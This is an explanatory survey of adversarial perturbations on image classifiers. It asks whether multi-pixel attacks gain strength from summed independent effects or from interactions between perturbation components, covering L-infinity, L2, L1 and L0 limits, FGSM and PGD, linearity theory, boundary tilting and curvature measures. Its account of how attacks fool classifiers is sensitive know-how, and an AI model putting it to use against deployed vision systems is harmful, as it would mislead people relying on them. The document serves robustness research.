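# Interactions between the components of adversarial perturbations, and whether they explain the strength of multi-pixel attacks

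## Perturbation components and the question of joint strength

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model get the input wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. A typical perturbation alters thousands of pixels at once, each by an amount that is hard to see. A classifier that withstands any one of these alterations can still fail when they are combined. This may be because the small effects of the alterations add up, or because the alterations reinforce each other, making their combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. Both can be true of the same perturbation, and it would then be useful to know how much each contributes.

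### Scores and losses

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale to lie between 0 and 1. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Inception v3, one of the networks they attacked, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, from these values. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which can serve as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

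Two common measures of how wrong a network's answer is are the cross-entropy loss and the logit margin. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class. It is close to zero when the network is confidently right and has no upper limit when it is wrong. The logit margin, which is computed without the softmax, is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class, so it is negative for a correct answer and positive for a mistake. With only two classes, the loss equals log(1 + e^margin), so loss and margin rise together but not in proportion.

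The function an attacker optimises affects how large a perturbation the attack needs. Carlini and Wagner compared seven such functions and found that attacks using the worst one needed perturbations three times as large as those using the best. A difference of logits was among the best, and cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was the worst.

### Limits on the attacker

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines an attack by a set of allowed perturbations around each image. The attacker searches this set for the perturbation with the highest loss. Four measures of size are commonly used to define the set.

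- L-infinity is the largest change to any single colour value. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, cap it at 16/255, that is, 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Every value may move that far.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of squared changes. It can stay small when a great many values change slightly.
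- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, allow a total of 4 on the small images of the CIFAR collections and 20 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs.
- L0 is the number of changed values or pixels, however far each one moves. In *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, the tests run from 10 to 100 changed pixels.

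### Gradient attacks

The attacks mostly use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. It computes the gradient L′ at the clean image and moves every value by the full cap ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the perturbation is δ = ε · sign(L′). If the loss were exactly linear, no other perturbation under the same cap would raise it more.

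Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. After each step, it moves the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the allowed set (the projection), then recomputes the gradient at the current image. The projection clips each value of the perturbation under an L-infinity limit and shrinks the whole perturbation under an L2 limit. Wang and colleagues run 100 steps of 2/255 each. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they treat it as about the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

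The L0 norm counts the changed values, and a count has no useful gradient. *σ-zero* (2024) therefore replaces it with a smooth sum of terms δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), each of which is zero for an unchanged value and close to one when δᵢ² is much larger than σ.

A one-step attack chooses the direction of each change from the clean image, without accounting for changes to other values. A multi-step attack computes its later steps on an image that already carries part of the perturbation, so it can adjust the change to one value based on the changes to others. This allows it to exploit interactions, but whether it gains much by doing so is an empirical question.

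### The unit of analysis

A perturbation component is one unit of the perturbation that an analyst can switch on or off while leaving the rest alone. The literature uses colour values, pixels and image regions as components. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. The earlier Jacobian-based saliency map attack counts each colour value separately, so an edited pixel counts as one change under Carlini and Wagner's convention and up to three under the earlier one. Shirian and colleagues also treat each colour value as a separate coordinate. Wang and colleagues divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid and use the 256 regions as components, because measuring interactions pixel by pixel would take too much computation.

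The choice of components affects how much interaction is measured. If two neighbouring pixels strongly reinforce each other, this counts as an interaction when the components are pixels, but it becomes part of a single region's effect when the components are regions and both pixels fall in the same one. If the whole image is one region, there are no interactions, whatever the network does. Wang and colleagues report that adjacent components usually interact much more strongly than distant ones, so a coarse grid can leave much of the interaction unmeasured. Any figure for interaction strength therefore needs to be given with the components used.

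(The term itself is not uniform. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, call a cluster of strongly interacting pixels a "perturbation component". There the cluster is a result of the analysis and not its starting unit.)

### Attack utility and interaction

Let Ω be the set of all components of a finished perturbation and S any subset of it. The attack utility v(S) is the loss or the logit margin when only the components in S are applied to the clean image. Wang, Ren and colleagues use the margin. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the loss and subtracts the loss of the clean image so that v(∅) is zero. The subtraction does not affect the quantities below, because each is a difference between utilities.

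The single effect of component i is v({i}) − v(∅). The joint effect is v(Ω) − v(∅). The interaction of components i and j, in the context of a set S that contains neither, is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

This second difference is what i adds when j is present minus what i adds when j is absent. Swapping i and j leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe a positive value as "1+1>2", a value near zero as an ordinary sum, and a negative value as two components interfering with each other. The value can vary with the context S. Averaging it over contexts gives the Shapley interaction index, which is the form most papers report, including *SwitchPatch* (2025), a paper on physical-world attacks.

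The interaction share is a convenient summary of a whole perturbation. It is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, divided by the joint effect. It is not a standard measure, but it directly gives the proportion of the joint effect due to interactions.

Suppose a perturbation has two components, and the clean image has a margin of −1.5, so the classifier is correct. Each component alone raises the margin to −0.5, a single effect of 1, and the classifier stays correct. Here are three possible results of applying both.

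| Margin with both | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Interaction | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 33% |
| +0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| +0.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −25% |

In every row, the two components together cause the classifier to make an error, though neither does so alone. This happens even in the row where the components partly cancel. The label changes when the combined effect crosses a threshold, which can happen even if that effect is equal to or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. So the common observation that a joint change succeeds where single changes fail is not evidence of a positive interaction.

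For the middle row, suppose there are only two classes and take the loss as the utility instead of the margin. The loss is 0.20 on the clean image, 0.47 with either component and 0.97 with both. The joint effect is now 0.77 against a sum of single effects of 0.55, and the interaction share is 29%. The network is unchanged, and the interaction comes entirely from the curve that converts a margin into a loss. Interactions measured in the loss therefore include this one as well as any that arise inside the network.

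With more than two components, the excess of the joint effect over the sum of the single effects is still a sum of pair interactions, one for each pair. If the components are switched on one at a time, in any order, each adds its single effect plus its interactions with the components already on. The context for each interaction is the set of components switched on before the earlier of the two. With 256 regions there are 32,640 pairs, so an average interaction of only 0.001 would add about 33 to the joint effect. Strong interactions of opposite signs can also cancel, leaving a share of zero.

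### Many pixels against few

Perturbations of many pixels can be stronger than perturbations of few even when the joint effect does not exceed the sum of the single effects. In a linear classifier, for example, the margin between two classes is a weighted sum of the colour values, so every interaction is exactly zero. Under an L-infinity cap, each further value the attacker may change still adds its own contribution, so the total grows with the number of values while the cap stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues built their account of adversarial examples on this fact.

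The inference also fails in the other direction, because a positive interaction between values does not guarantee that changing more of them makes an attack stronger. An L1 limit caps the total change across all values, so the best attack on a linear classifier puts as much of that change as it can on the value with the largest weight. A modest positive interaction between two values with smaller weights may not be enough to make spreading the change worthwhile. Whether many pixels beat few therefore depends partly on how the limit measures the perturbation. An L-infinity limit caps each value separately, so changing one more pixel leaves the limit on the others unchanged, and a perturbation of more pixels is simply larger in total.

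Shirian and colleagues come closest to holding the perturbation size fixed. They kept the same L1 limit and capped the change to each colour value, which forces the attack to spread its changes out. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained network and image dataset, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate and reduced the largest single change by a median of 80%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate from 89% to 85%, while the effective number of changed values grew more than eightfold.

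Concentrated changes are therefore mostly dispensable, but it doesn't follow that spread-out changes are better. The cap cannot make the best possible attack any stronger, because every perturbation that obeys it was already allowed without it. The authors attributed the two cases where success rose to the optimiser. They also found that clipping a finished perturbation to fit the cap worked far worse than searching under the cap from the start, by up to 88 percentage points. Clipping removes part of the total change, which would weaken an attack even on a linear classifier, so this gap is not clear evidence that the changes depend on each other. The experiment recorded success rates and not the utility of subsets, so it cannot determine the interaction share.

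The success rate of one-pixel attacks is also weak evidence about the single effects inside a perturbation of 100,000 values. A component's single effect is the effect it has alone, at its size in the perturbation, which is perhaps a few brightness steps. A one-pixel attacker looks for the most vulnerable pixel and may push it all the way to black or white.

### Interactions between input pixels

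When a perturbation component is absent, its pixel keeps its clean value, so v(∅) is the score of the clean image. Researchers also use the second-difference formula to study how classifiers combine the parts of a picture, but they mask the absent pixels, so v(∅) in those studies is the score of a fully masked image.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) mask some pixels of an image by setting them to an average over many samples, then measure the interactions between the remaining pixels. They compare the clean image with the attacked one and find that the attack mainly changes high-order interactions, meaning those between two pixels when many others are visible. This result describes how the visible parts of an image combine into a class score, but not how much more is gained by perturbing two pixels together than by perturbing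 them separately.

The interaction between input pixels can differ greatly from the interaction between perturbation components. In a toy example, the score of the true class is the product of two pixel values, both pixels are 1 in the clean image, and masking sets a pixel to 0. Masking either pixel reduces the score to 0, so the entire clean score of 1 comes from the interaction between input pixels. If an attack lowers both pixels by 0.1, the score falls to 0.81, and the entire loss of 0.19 appears as a change in that interaction. But lowering either pixel alone reduces the score by 0.1, so the joint loss is slightly less than the sum of the two separate losses. The interaction between the perturbation components is therefore only -0.01.

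The two are easy to confuse, and papers don't always distinguish them clearly. Ren and colleagues open by saying that perturbed pixels interact to form a pattern for attacking, but then measure something different. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) repeats their finding that perturbations "primarily affect high-order interactions" without mentioning the masking, so a reader could well take it as a claim about how the parts of a perturbation combine. Ren and colleagues also drop the effects of single pixels from their decomposition because the importance of one pixel is usually small. Doing the same for perturbation components would remove the quantity in dispute, which is the sum of a great many small single effects.

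Interactions between input pixels and interactions between perturbation components can even differ in sign. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) reports that interactions between input pixels shift towards negative values after an attack, as if the perturbation broke up their cooperation. Wang and colleagues find positive average interactions between the components of ordinary multi-step attacks. These results are compatible because the first concerns the pixels' support for a class, while the second concerns the damage done by changing them.

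Whether interactions are between input pixels or perturbation components depends on which image v(∅) refers to. *H-Sets* (2026) describes a method, MoXI, that reveals pixels one at a time, each time picking the one that raises the network's confidence most, so the interactions in MoXI are between input pixels. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts from a real handwritten 1 and moves selected pixels towards their values in a 7. Because the starting point is an intact image, its interactions are formally of the same kind as those between perturbation components, although the change is plainly visible. In that experiment, the network gave the 7 a probability of at least one half after 14 edits when pixels were chosen by the size of their change, and after four or five when they were chosen by game-theoretic scores.

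## Strength from adding up independent effects

The simplest explanation of why many small changes succeed together is that their separate effects add up, without any interactions. A perturbation δ changes a linear score w·x + b by w·δ, which is the sum of the single effects wᵢδᵢ. Networks are not linear, but a smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, with its gradient in place of the weights.

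(With more than two classes, even a linear classifier needs a qualification. The logit margin uses the highest-scoring wrong class, and if the perturbation changes which class that is, the margin bends at that point. The bend can produce interactions although every logit is linear.)

### Growth with the number of changed values

How fast the joint effect grows with the number of colour values changed depends on the limit on the attacker. Suppose k values have gradients of the same size g, and the attacker moves each one in the direction that raises the score. Under an L-infinity cap of ε, every value moves by the full ε and contributes gε, so the total is k·gε. Under an L2 budget of ρ, the best choice is to move each value by ρ/√k, which gives a total of k·g·ρ/√k = √k·gρ. Under an L1 budget of τ, an equal split moves each value by τ/k, so the total is gτ regardless of k. The last column of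 the table below compares changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels, three colours) with changing only one.

| Limit | Change to each value | Joint effect | Factor for 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity cap ε | ε | k·gε | 3,072 |
| L2 budget ρ | ρ/√k | √k·gρ | about 55 |
| L1 budget τ | τ/k | gτ | 1 |

Real gradients differ in size from one input value to the next. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, the best attack raises the loss by the attack's size times a norm of the gradient, and the limit on the attacker determines which norm. The norm is the sum of the absolute gradients under an L-infinity limit, the square root of the sum of their squares under an L2 limit, and the largest absolute gradient under an L1 limit.

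### Spreading a fixed L1 budget

The L1 row of the table suggests a way to test whether the score is linear. If the score is linear and the gradients are equal, an attacker gains nothing by spreading a fixed L1 budget over more values. If the gradients are unequal, spreading weakens the attack. For example, if the 3,072 gradients followed a bell curve around zero, an even spread over all of them would achieve only about a fifth of what the single best value achieves. When Shirian and colleagues forced L1 attacks to spread out, success usually dropped slightly. This is the direction expected from a linear score, but success rates are too coarse to check whether the size of the drop also fits.

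If an attack gets stronger when it spreads the same L1 budget over more values, the score is not a linear function with equal gradients. This doesn't show that the values interact, because there are several other causes to rule out first.

One is saturation, since the effect of a single value may level off as the value moves further. Suppose each value raises the margin by one unit per unit of change until it has moved by 0.2, and by nothing after that. An attacker with an L1 budget of 1 can raise the margin by 0.2 by changing one value, or by 1.0 by changing five values by 0.2 each. Spreading the change makes the attack five times as strong, even though the margin is a sum of separate functions and every interaction is zero. To detect saturation, one can measure the single effects again at the smaller size used in the joint attack. If they add up to the joint effect, saturation explains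 the whole gain.

The pixel range can have a similar effect. On the scale from 0 to 1, a colour value of 0.4 can rise by at most 0.6, and an L1 budget of 4 needs at least four values. A one-value attack therefore can't use the full budget of the attack it is compared with. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example with a linear classifier. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, no weight exceeds 1/√d in absolute value, where d is the number of inputs, and the clean score is at least 1. To bring the score to zero, the changes must total at least √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. No value can move by more than 2, so every attack on fewer than 28 values fails. An attack on more values may succeed, but the changes don't interact in either case.

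The comparison must also use the best single value. If the one-value attack changes a value with a small gradient, the spread-out attack can be stronger just because it includes values with larger gradients. The utility should be the logit margin rather than the loss, because the loss adds interactions of its own.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the additive account in 2014, when researchers usually attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They note that an image with 8 bits per colour value discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond when every value changes by less than that. But if a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, the best perturbation under a cap of ε changes its score by εmn, which can be large even when ε is imperceptibly small.

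The changes must match the signs of the weights for their effects to add up. If each of k values moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically about √k·gε. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 55 times smaller than the aligned total. An additive score can therefore be very sensitive to a chosen perturbation but barely affected by random noise of the same size. This suggests that training on noise should be a poor defence, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it was. They tested maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 caused an error rate of 89.4% in an ordinary maxout network. In networks trained with random noise of up to the same size, the rate was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

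Their other experiments compare linear models with deep ones. At the same cap on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier, whose logits are linear in the image, got 99.9% of the attacked images wrong, more than the deep maxout network did. The error rate of a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack. Because that model is linear, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation the cap allows. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an 87% error rate at ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images.

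These results show that addition alone can be enough in linear models, but they are weaker evidence about deep networks. When a one-step attack succeeds, the gradient at the clean image pointed in a useful direction, but the joint effect may still have been larger or smaller than the sum of the single effects. Goodfellow and colleagues provided more direct evidence when they varied ε for one image and plotted the logits of a maxout network. The curves were clearly piecewise linear. Between the clean image and a curve's first kink, the joint effect grows at exactly the rate given by the gradients at the clean image. After the kink it does not, and the plot covers only one image.

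They also tested whether different models make the same mistakes, using attacked digits that both a maxout network and a second model got wrong. A shallow softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network in 84.6% of cases. A radial basis function network, which is confident only near a learned centre, did so in 54.3%. This suggests that the maxout network's errors have a large linear part, but the comparison does not measure how large that part is for a single perturbation.

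Later measurements conflict on how linear trained networks are. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that networks closely follow their linear approximation over a small adversarial step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports unusually many changes of slope in the gradient-sign direction and therefore rejects the linear explanation.

### Gradients and image size

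The argument from dimension overstates the effect in neural networks, because εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight m stays the same, and in a neural network m shrinks as n grows. Training usually starts from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals at the same scale from layer to layer. For a single neuron with d inputs, the typical weight is then about 1/√d, so an attack that moves every input by ε changes the output by roughly d·ε/√d, or ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore replace growth proportional to d with growth proportional to √d. If an image goes from 32 to 256 pixels on each side, d grows 64-fold but the effect of the attack grows only eightfold.

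This growth differs from the growth in the table, where the classifier is fixed and the attacker changes more of its inputs. Here the classifier itself has more inputs, each with a smaller weight.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d law for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of any depth at the start of training. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the proof assumes that each ReLU sets half of its inputs to zero, independently of the weights. It also assumes that the weights have mean zero and variance equal to two divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, that weights within a neuron are uncorrelated, and that weights in different layers are independent. Residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, do not satisfy these assumptions, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

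The law holds for every norm only because the budget is assumed to grow with the image, keeping the change per pixel constant. Under the same formula, the attack's effect does not grow with d if the L2 budget is fixed, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if the L1 budget is fixed.

The assumptions about the weights stop holding once training begins, so the authors also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, then trained separate networks for each size, with similar structures and the same number of parameters. Copying adds no information, so any change in vulnerability has to come from the classifier. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradients still grew in proportion to √d and the networks became more vulnerable as image size increased, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Training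 on projected-gradient attacks weakened this trend. Enough of this training eliminated it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. Across networks trained in different ways, the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, and defences built on one-step attacks gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness as defences built on iterative ones. These results are good evidence that the additive part matters, but they come from comparing networks rather than from switching the components of one perturbation on and off. The experiment also capped perturbations at only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a twelfth of the cap Wang and colleagues used when they measured interactions, and a linear approximation is most accurate for the smallest changes.

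*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute this trend to the classifiers, but the 2026 paper leaves open whether it comes from the architecture or from the geometry of high-dimensional data.

### Random networks

For networks with random weights, there are proofs that small perturbations are enough to change the predicted class, which is the sign of the network's single output. Some of these proofs rely on showing that the network is nearly linear.

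A random linear function already shows the effect. If w points in a random direction, |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d, where ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length, because most of the terms cancel. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, so it is about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 1/55 of the image's length. Daniely and Schacham extended this result to a class of random networks. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that a single step along the gradient is enough, as did Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). All three results hold with high probability over the random weights.

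| Result | Network | Condition on the widths | Attack that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer far narrower than the one before | Gradient flow, or many very small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation | Hidden layer large, but less than exponential in d | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | At least about d·log²d, and less than exponential in d | One gradient step |
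| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, any fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham's proof does not require a linear network. They show that near the clean image the gradient's length stays above some constant, because most active neurons stay active. The output at the clean image is at most about √(log d) when the image has length √d, so an attacker who keeps following the gradient will flip the output's sign within a short distance. The gradient may change direction along the way, so the result is compatible with substantial interactions.

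Bubeck and colleagues show that the network is nearly linear close to the input. For an image of length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both of constant size, while the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a norm of only about 1/√d. A step of constant length is enough to change the output's sign, and the gradient changes by only about 1/√d over such a step. The ReLU function has no second derivative at its kink, so for ReLU networks they bound the change in the gradient directly, using the fact that a short step switches few neurons on or off.

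For smooth activations, this argument also limits the interaction share. Let h be the largest norm of the Hessian near the image. The joint effect and the sum of the single effects each differ from the first-order prediction by at most ½h‖δ‖², so they differ from each other by at most h‖δ‖². If h is near 1/√d and the step has constant length, the interaction share is of order 1/√d and vanishes as d grows. At 3,072 inputs, 1/√d is about 2%, but this estimate omits constants and logarithms that could be large.

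A fixed L-infinity cap gives a weaker guarantee. If every value moves by ε, the length of the perturbation is ε√d, which grows as fast as the length of the image. The same calculation then limits the share to a constant multiple of ε, which is small for a small cap but does not shrink as images get larger.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to deeper networks by tracking how the gradient changes layer by layer. Their result requires depth to stay fixed as the input size d grows. They also proved that when depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so it has no adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues tested networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, a single step changed the sign of the output in all 10,000 trials once the input size and the width both exceeded 50. Deeper networks needed larger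 values of both.

Near-linearity is sufficient for adversarial examples in random networks but not necessary. The theorem in Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) requires only that the first layer be a suitable random convolution. Any layered network may follow it, however nonlinear, so the theorem places no limit on interactions between a perturbation's components.

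None of these theorems covers trained image classifiers, because training changes the weights. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. The images had length 28, and for most of them they found adversarial examples a few units away. The additive account predicts such short distances, but a strongly curved network could also produce them. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent can lead to adversarial examples in a trained network, though for a different distribution of data.

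One gradient step does not explain every known case. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained on one-step attacks become fairly resistant to them but still fail against multi-step attacks. For these networks, the gradient at the clean image is evidently a poor guide to the loss nearby, and Bubeck and colleagues regard a theoretical explanation as an open challenge.

### The boundary-tilting objection

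Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that linearity does not imply vulnerability. Their first argument is that the change an attack makes to a linear score grows with the number of inputs, but so does the clean image's score, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio of the two stays constant, so the attack gets no easier.

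They tested this with a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, using 28 by 28 pixel images and the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. The error rate on clean images was 2.7% at both sizes. To make the classifier get 99% of the digits wrong, the perturbation needed an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. So the attack was equally visible at both sizes, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

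They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the pixels on the right about equally. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

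The objection is correct, but it concerns the size of the clean score rather than interactions between pixels. In the black-and-white problem, changing the 5,000 pixels on the right has exactly 5,000 times the effect of changing one, so the effects simply add up. The attack still needs large changes because the clean score is a sum over the same 5,000 pixels and is just as big. An L-infinity attack on a linear classifier with two classes succeeds when ε times the sum of the absolute weights exceeds the size of the clean score. Goodfellow and colleagues considered how the first quantity grows, and Tanay and Griffin point out that the clean score can grow with it.

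Whether the attack gains on the clean score as d increases depends on how well the weights match the images. If they match well, as in the black-and-white problem, the terms of w·x reinforce each other and the clean score grows in proportion to d. If the weights are random, most of the terms cancel and the clean score grows only as √d, so the attack gains on it. The theorems on random networks rely on this cancellation. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that small adversarial perturbations are possible for any linear classifier when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖.

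This may also be why the two experiments with enlarged images had different results. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier learned nearly the same smooth pattern of weights at both sizes, and that pattern fits the images equally well at either resolution. In the convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the gradients continued to scale as they do in networks with random weights, unless adversarial training prevented it.

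Tanay and Griffin propose boundary tilting as an alternative. Natural images vary a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put a large weight on a direction in which images hardly vary without changing its answers on ordinary images. This weight tilts the classifier's boundary until it runs close to the data. In one of their calculations, the variance in such a direction is a millionth of the variance in the direction that separates the classes. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving an image farther along the low-variance direction than natural images normally vary.

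Tilting could therefore explain why some gradients are large compared with the clean score. The boundary in this analysis stays flat as it tilts, so the interaction between any two colour values stays zero.

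## How linear image classifiers are within an attack's range

The linear explanation and boundary tilting both treat a network as nearly linear around the clean image, but whether it is depends on the distance from that image. An L-infinity cap of 8/255 lets a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image reach an L2 length of 1.74, but much shorter perturbations fool an ordinary network. When Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, accuracy fell from 95% to 51% at a length of 0.1 and to 2% at 0.25. A network could therefore be nearly linear as far as an attack needs to go, even if it is strongly nonlinear over the full distance the cap allows.

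### Measures of local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest gap between the loss and its first-order prediction anywhere in the allowed set:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, over all δ that change no value by more than ε.

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the image. If the loss is linear throughout the set, γ is zero. By definition, no allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. The search for the maximum uses 50 steps of projected gradient descent, so the measured γ can be too low but not too high.

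Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point nearby. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two,

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

averaged over images and over random changes η within the cap. It equals 1 when the loss is linear and is close to 0 when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Because η is random, the measure describes the surroundings of the image in general and not the path an attack takes.

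Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, use normalised curvature,

C(x) = ‖∇²ℓ(x)‖ / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The numerator is the size of the input Hessian in its most curved direction. Dividing by the gradient matters because scaling a function down shrinks its gradient and its Hessian together, without making the function any more linear. For the best first-order attack of L2 length ρ, the second-order term is at most ½Cρ times the first-order gain.

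All three are computed from the loss, so part of their value can come from the softmax. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is exactly linear, and the strongest allowed attack raises it from −5 to +5. The loss rises by 5.0, but the gradient at the clean image predicts a rise of only 0.07. γ is therefore 4.9, even though the network has no nonlinearity before the softmax. If 3,072 colour values contribute equally to the attack, the interaction share is zero in the margin and 99% in the loss.

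Normalised curvature has the same problem. When the margin is linear and the network is confidently right, C is about equal to the length of the margin's gradient, so a network with a steep linear margin has a high C. With only two classes, gradient alignment is unaffected because the loss gradient always points the same way as the margin gradient. With more classes, the softmax can also change the direction of the loss gradient.

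A test on the class scores avoids the softmax if the scores are logits. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), a paper on networks modelled on the eye, describes a test of the classification score's linearity along the fast gradient sign direction, up to twice the smallest perturbation that fools the network. The range of the test therefore depends on the distance an attack needs.

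### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, makes the network more linear. Srinivas and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. The average normalised curvature was 271 after ordinary training and 64 after training on L2 attacks of length 0.1. The Hessian shrank twelvefold, but the gradient also shrank by a factor of 2.5, so the fourfold drop in normalised curvature is the fairer comparison.

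Neither value guarantees linearity over the distance of an attack. At an L2 length of 0.05, the second-order term could be up to 6.8 times the first-order gain in the ordinary network and 1.6 times in the adversarially trained one. At 0.2, these upper limits rise to 27 and 6.4 times. In the ordinary network, the two terms could be equal at a length of 0.007, but accuracy does not halve until about 0.1.

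These upper limits assume that the attack follows the most curved direction, so the true nonlinearity may be much smaller. They also use an average of C over images. The ordinary network used a smooth activation with a very sharp bend instead of the ReLU, and the sharpness of that bend affects the Hessian.

The networks that Qin and colleagues trained with stronger adversarial training are closer to linear. These were wide residual networks, trained on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks of 8/255, with between one and 16 steps of projected gradient descent used to construct each attack. With four or more steps, γ on the training images was of the order of 0.1, compared with 10 for one or two steps. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because its true class has a probability of at most one half. If an attack raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.7 and the gap is 0.1, the gradient at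 the clean image predicts between 80% and 120% of the rise. So for the networks trained with four or more steps, the first-order prediction can be good for all the allowed perturbations, which have L2 lengths of up to 1.74.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion came closest to switching components on and off. They took perturbations that moved every colour value up or down by 8/255, reset different fractions of the values to their originals, and measured the gap between the loss and its first-order prediction on 512 test images. In both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the gap depended strongly on the L2 length of the remaining perturbation, even though the maximum change per value stayed the same.

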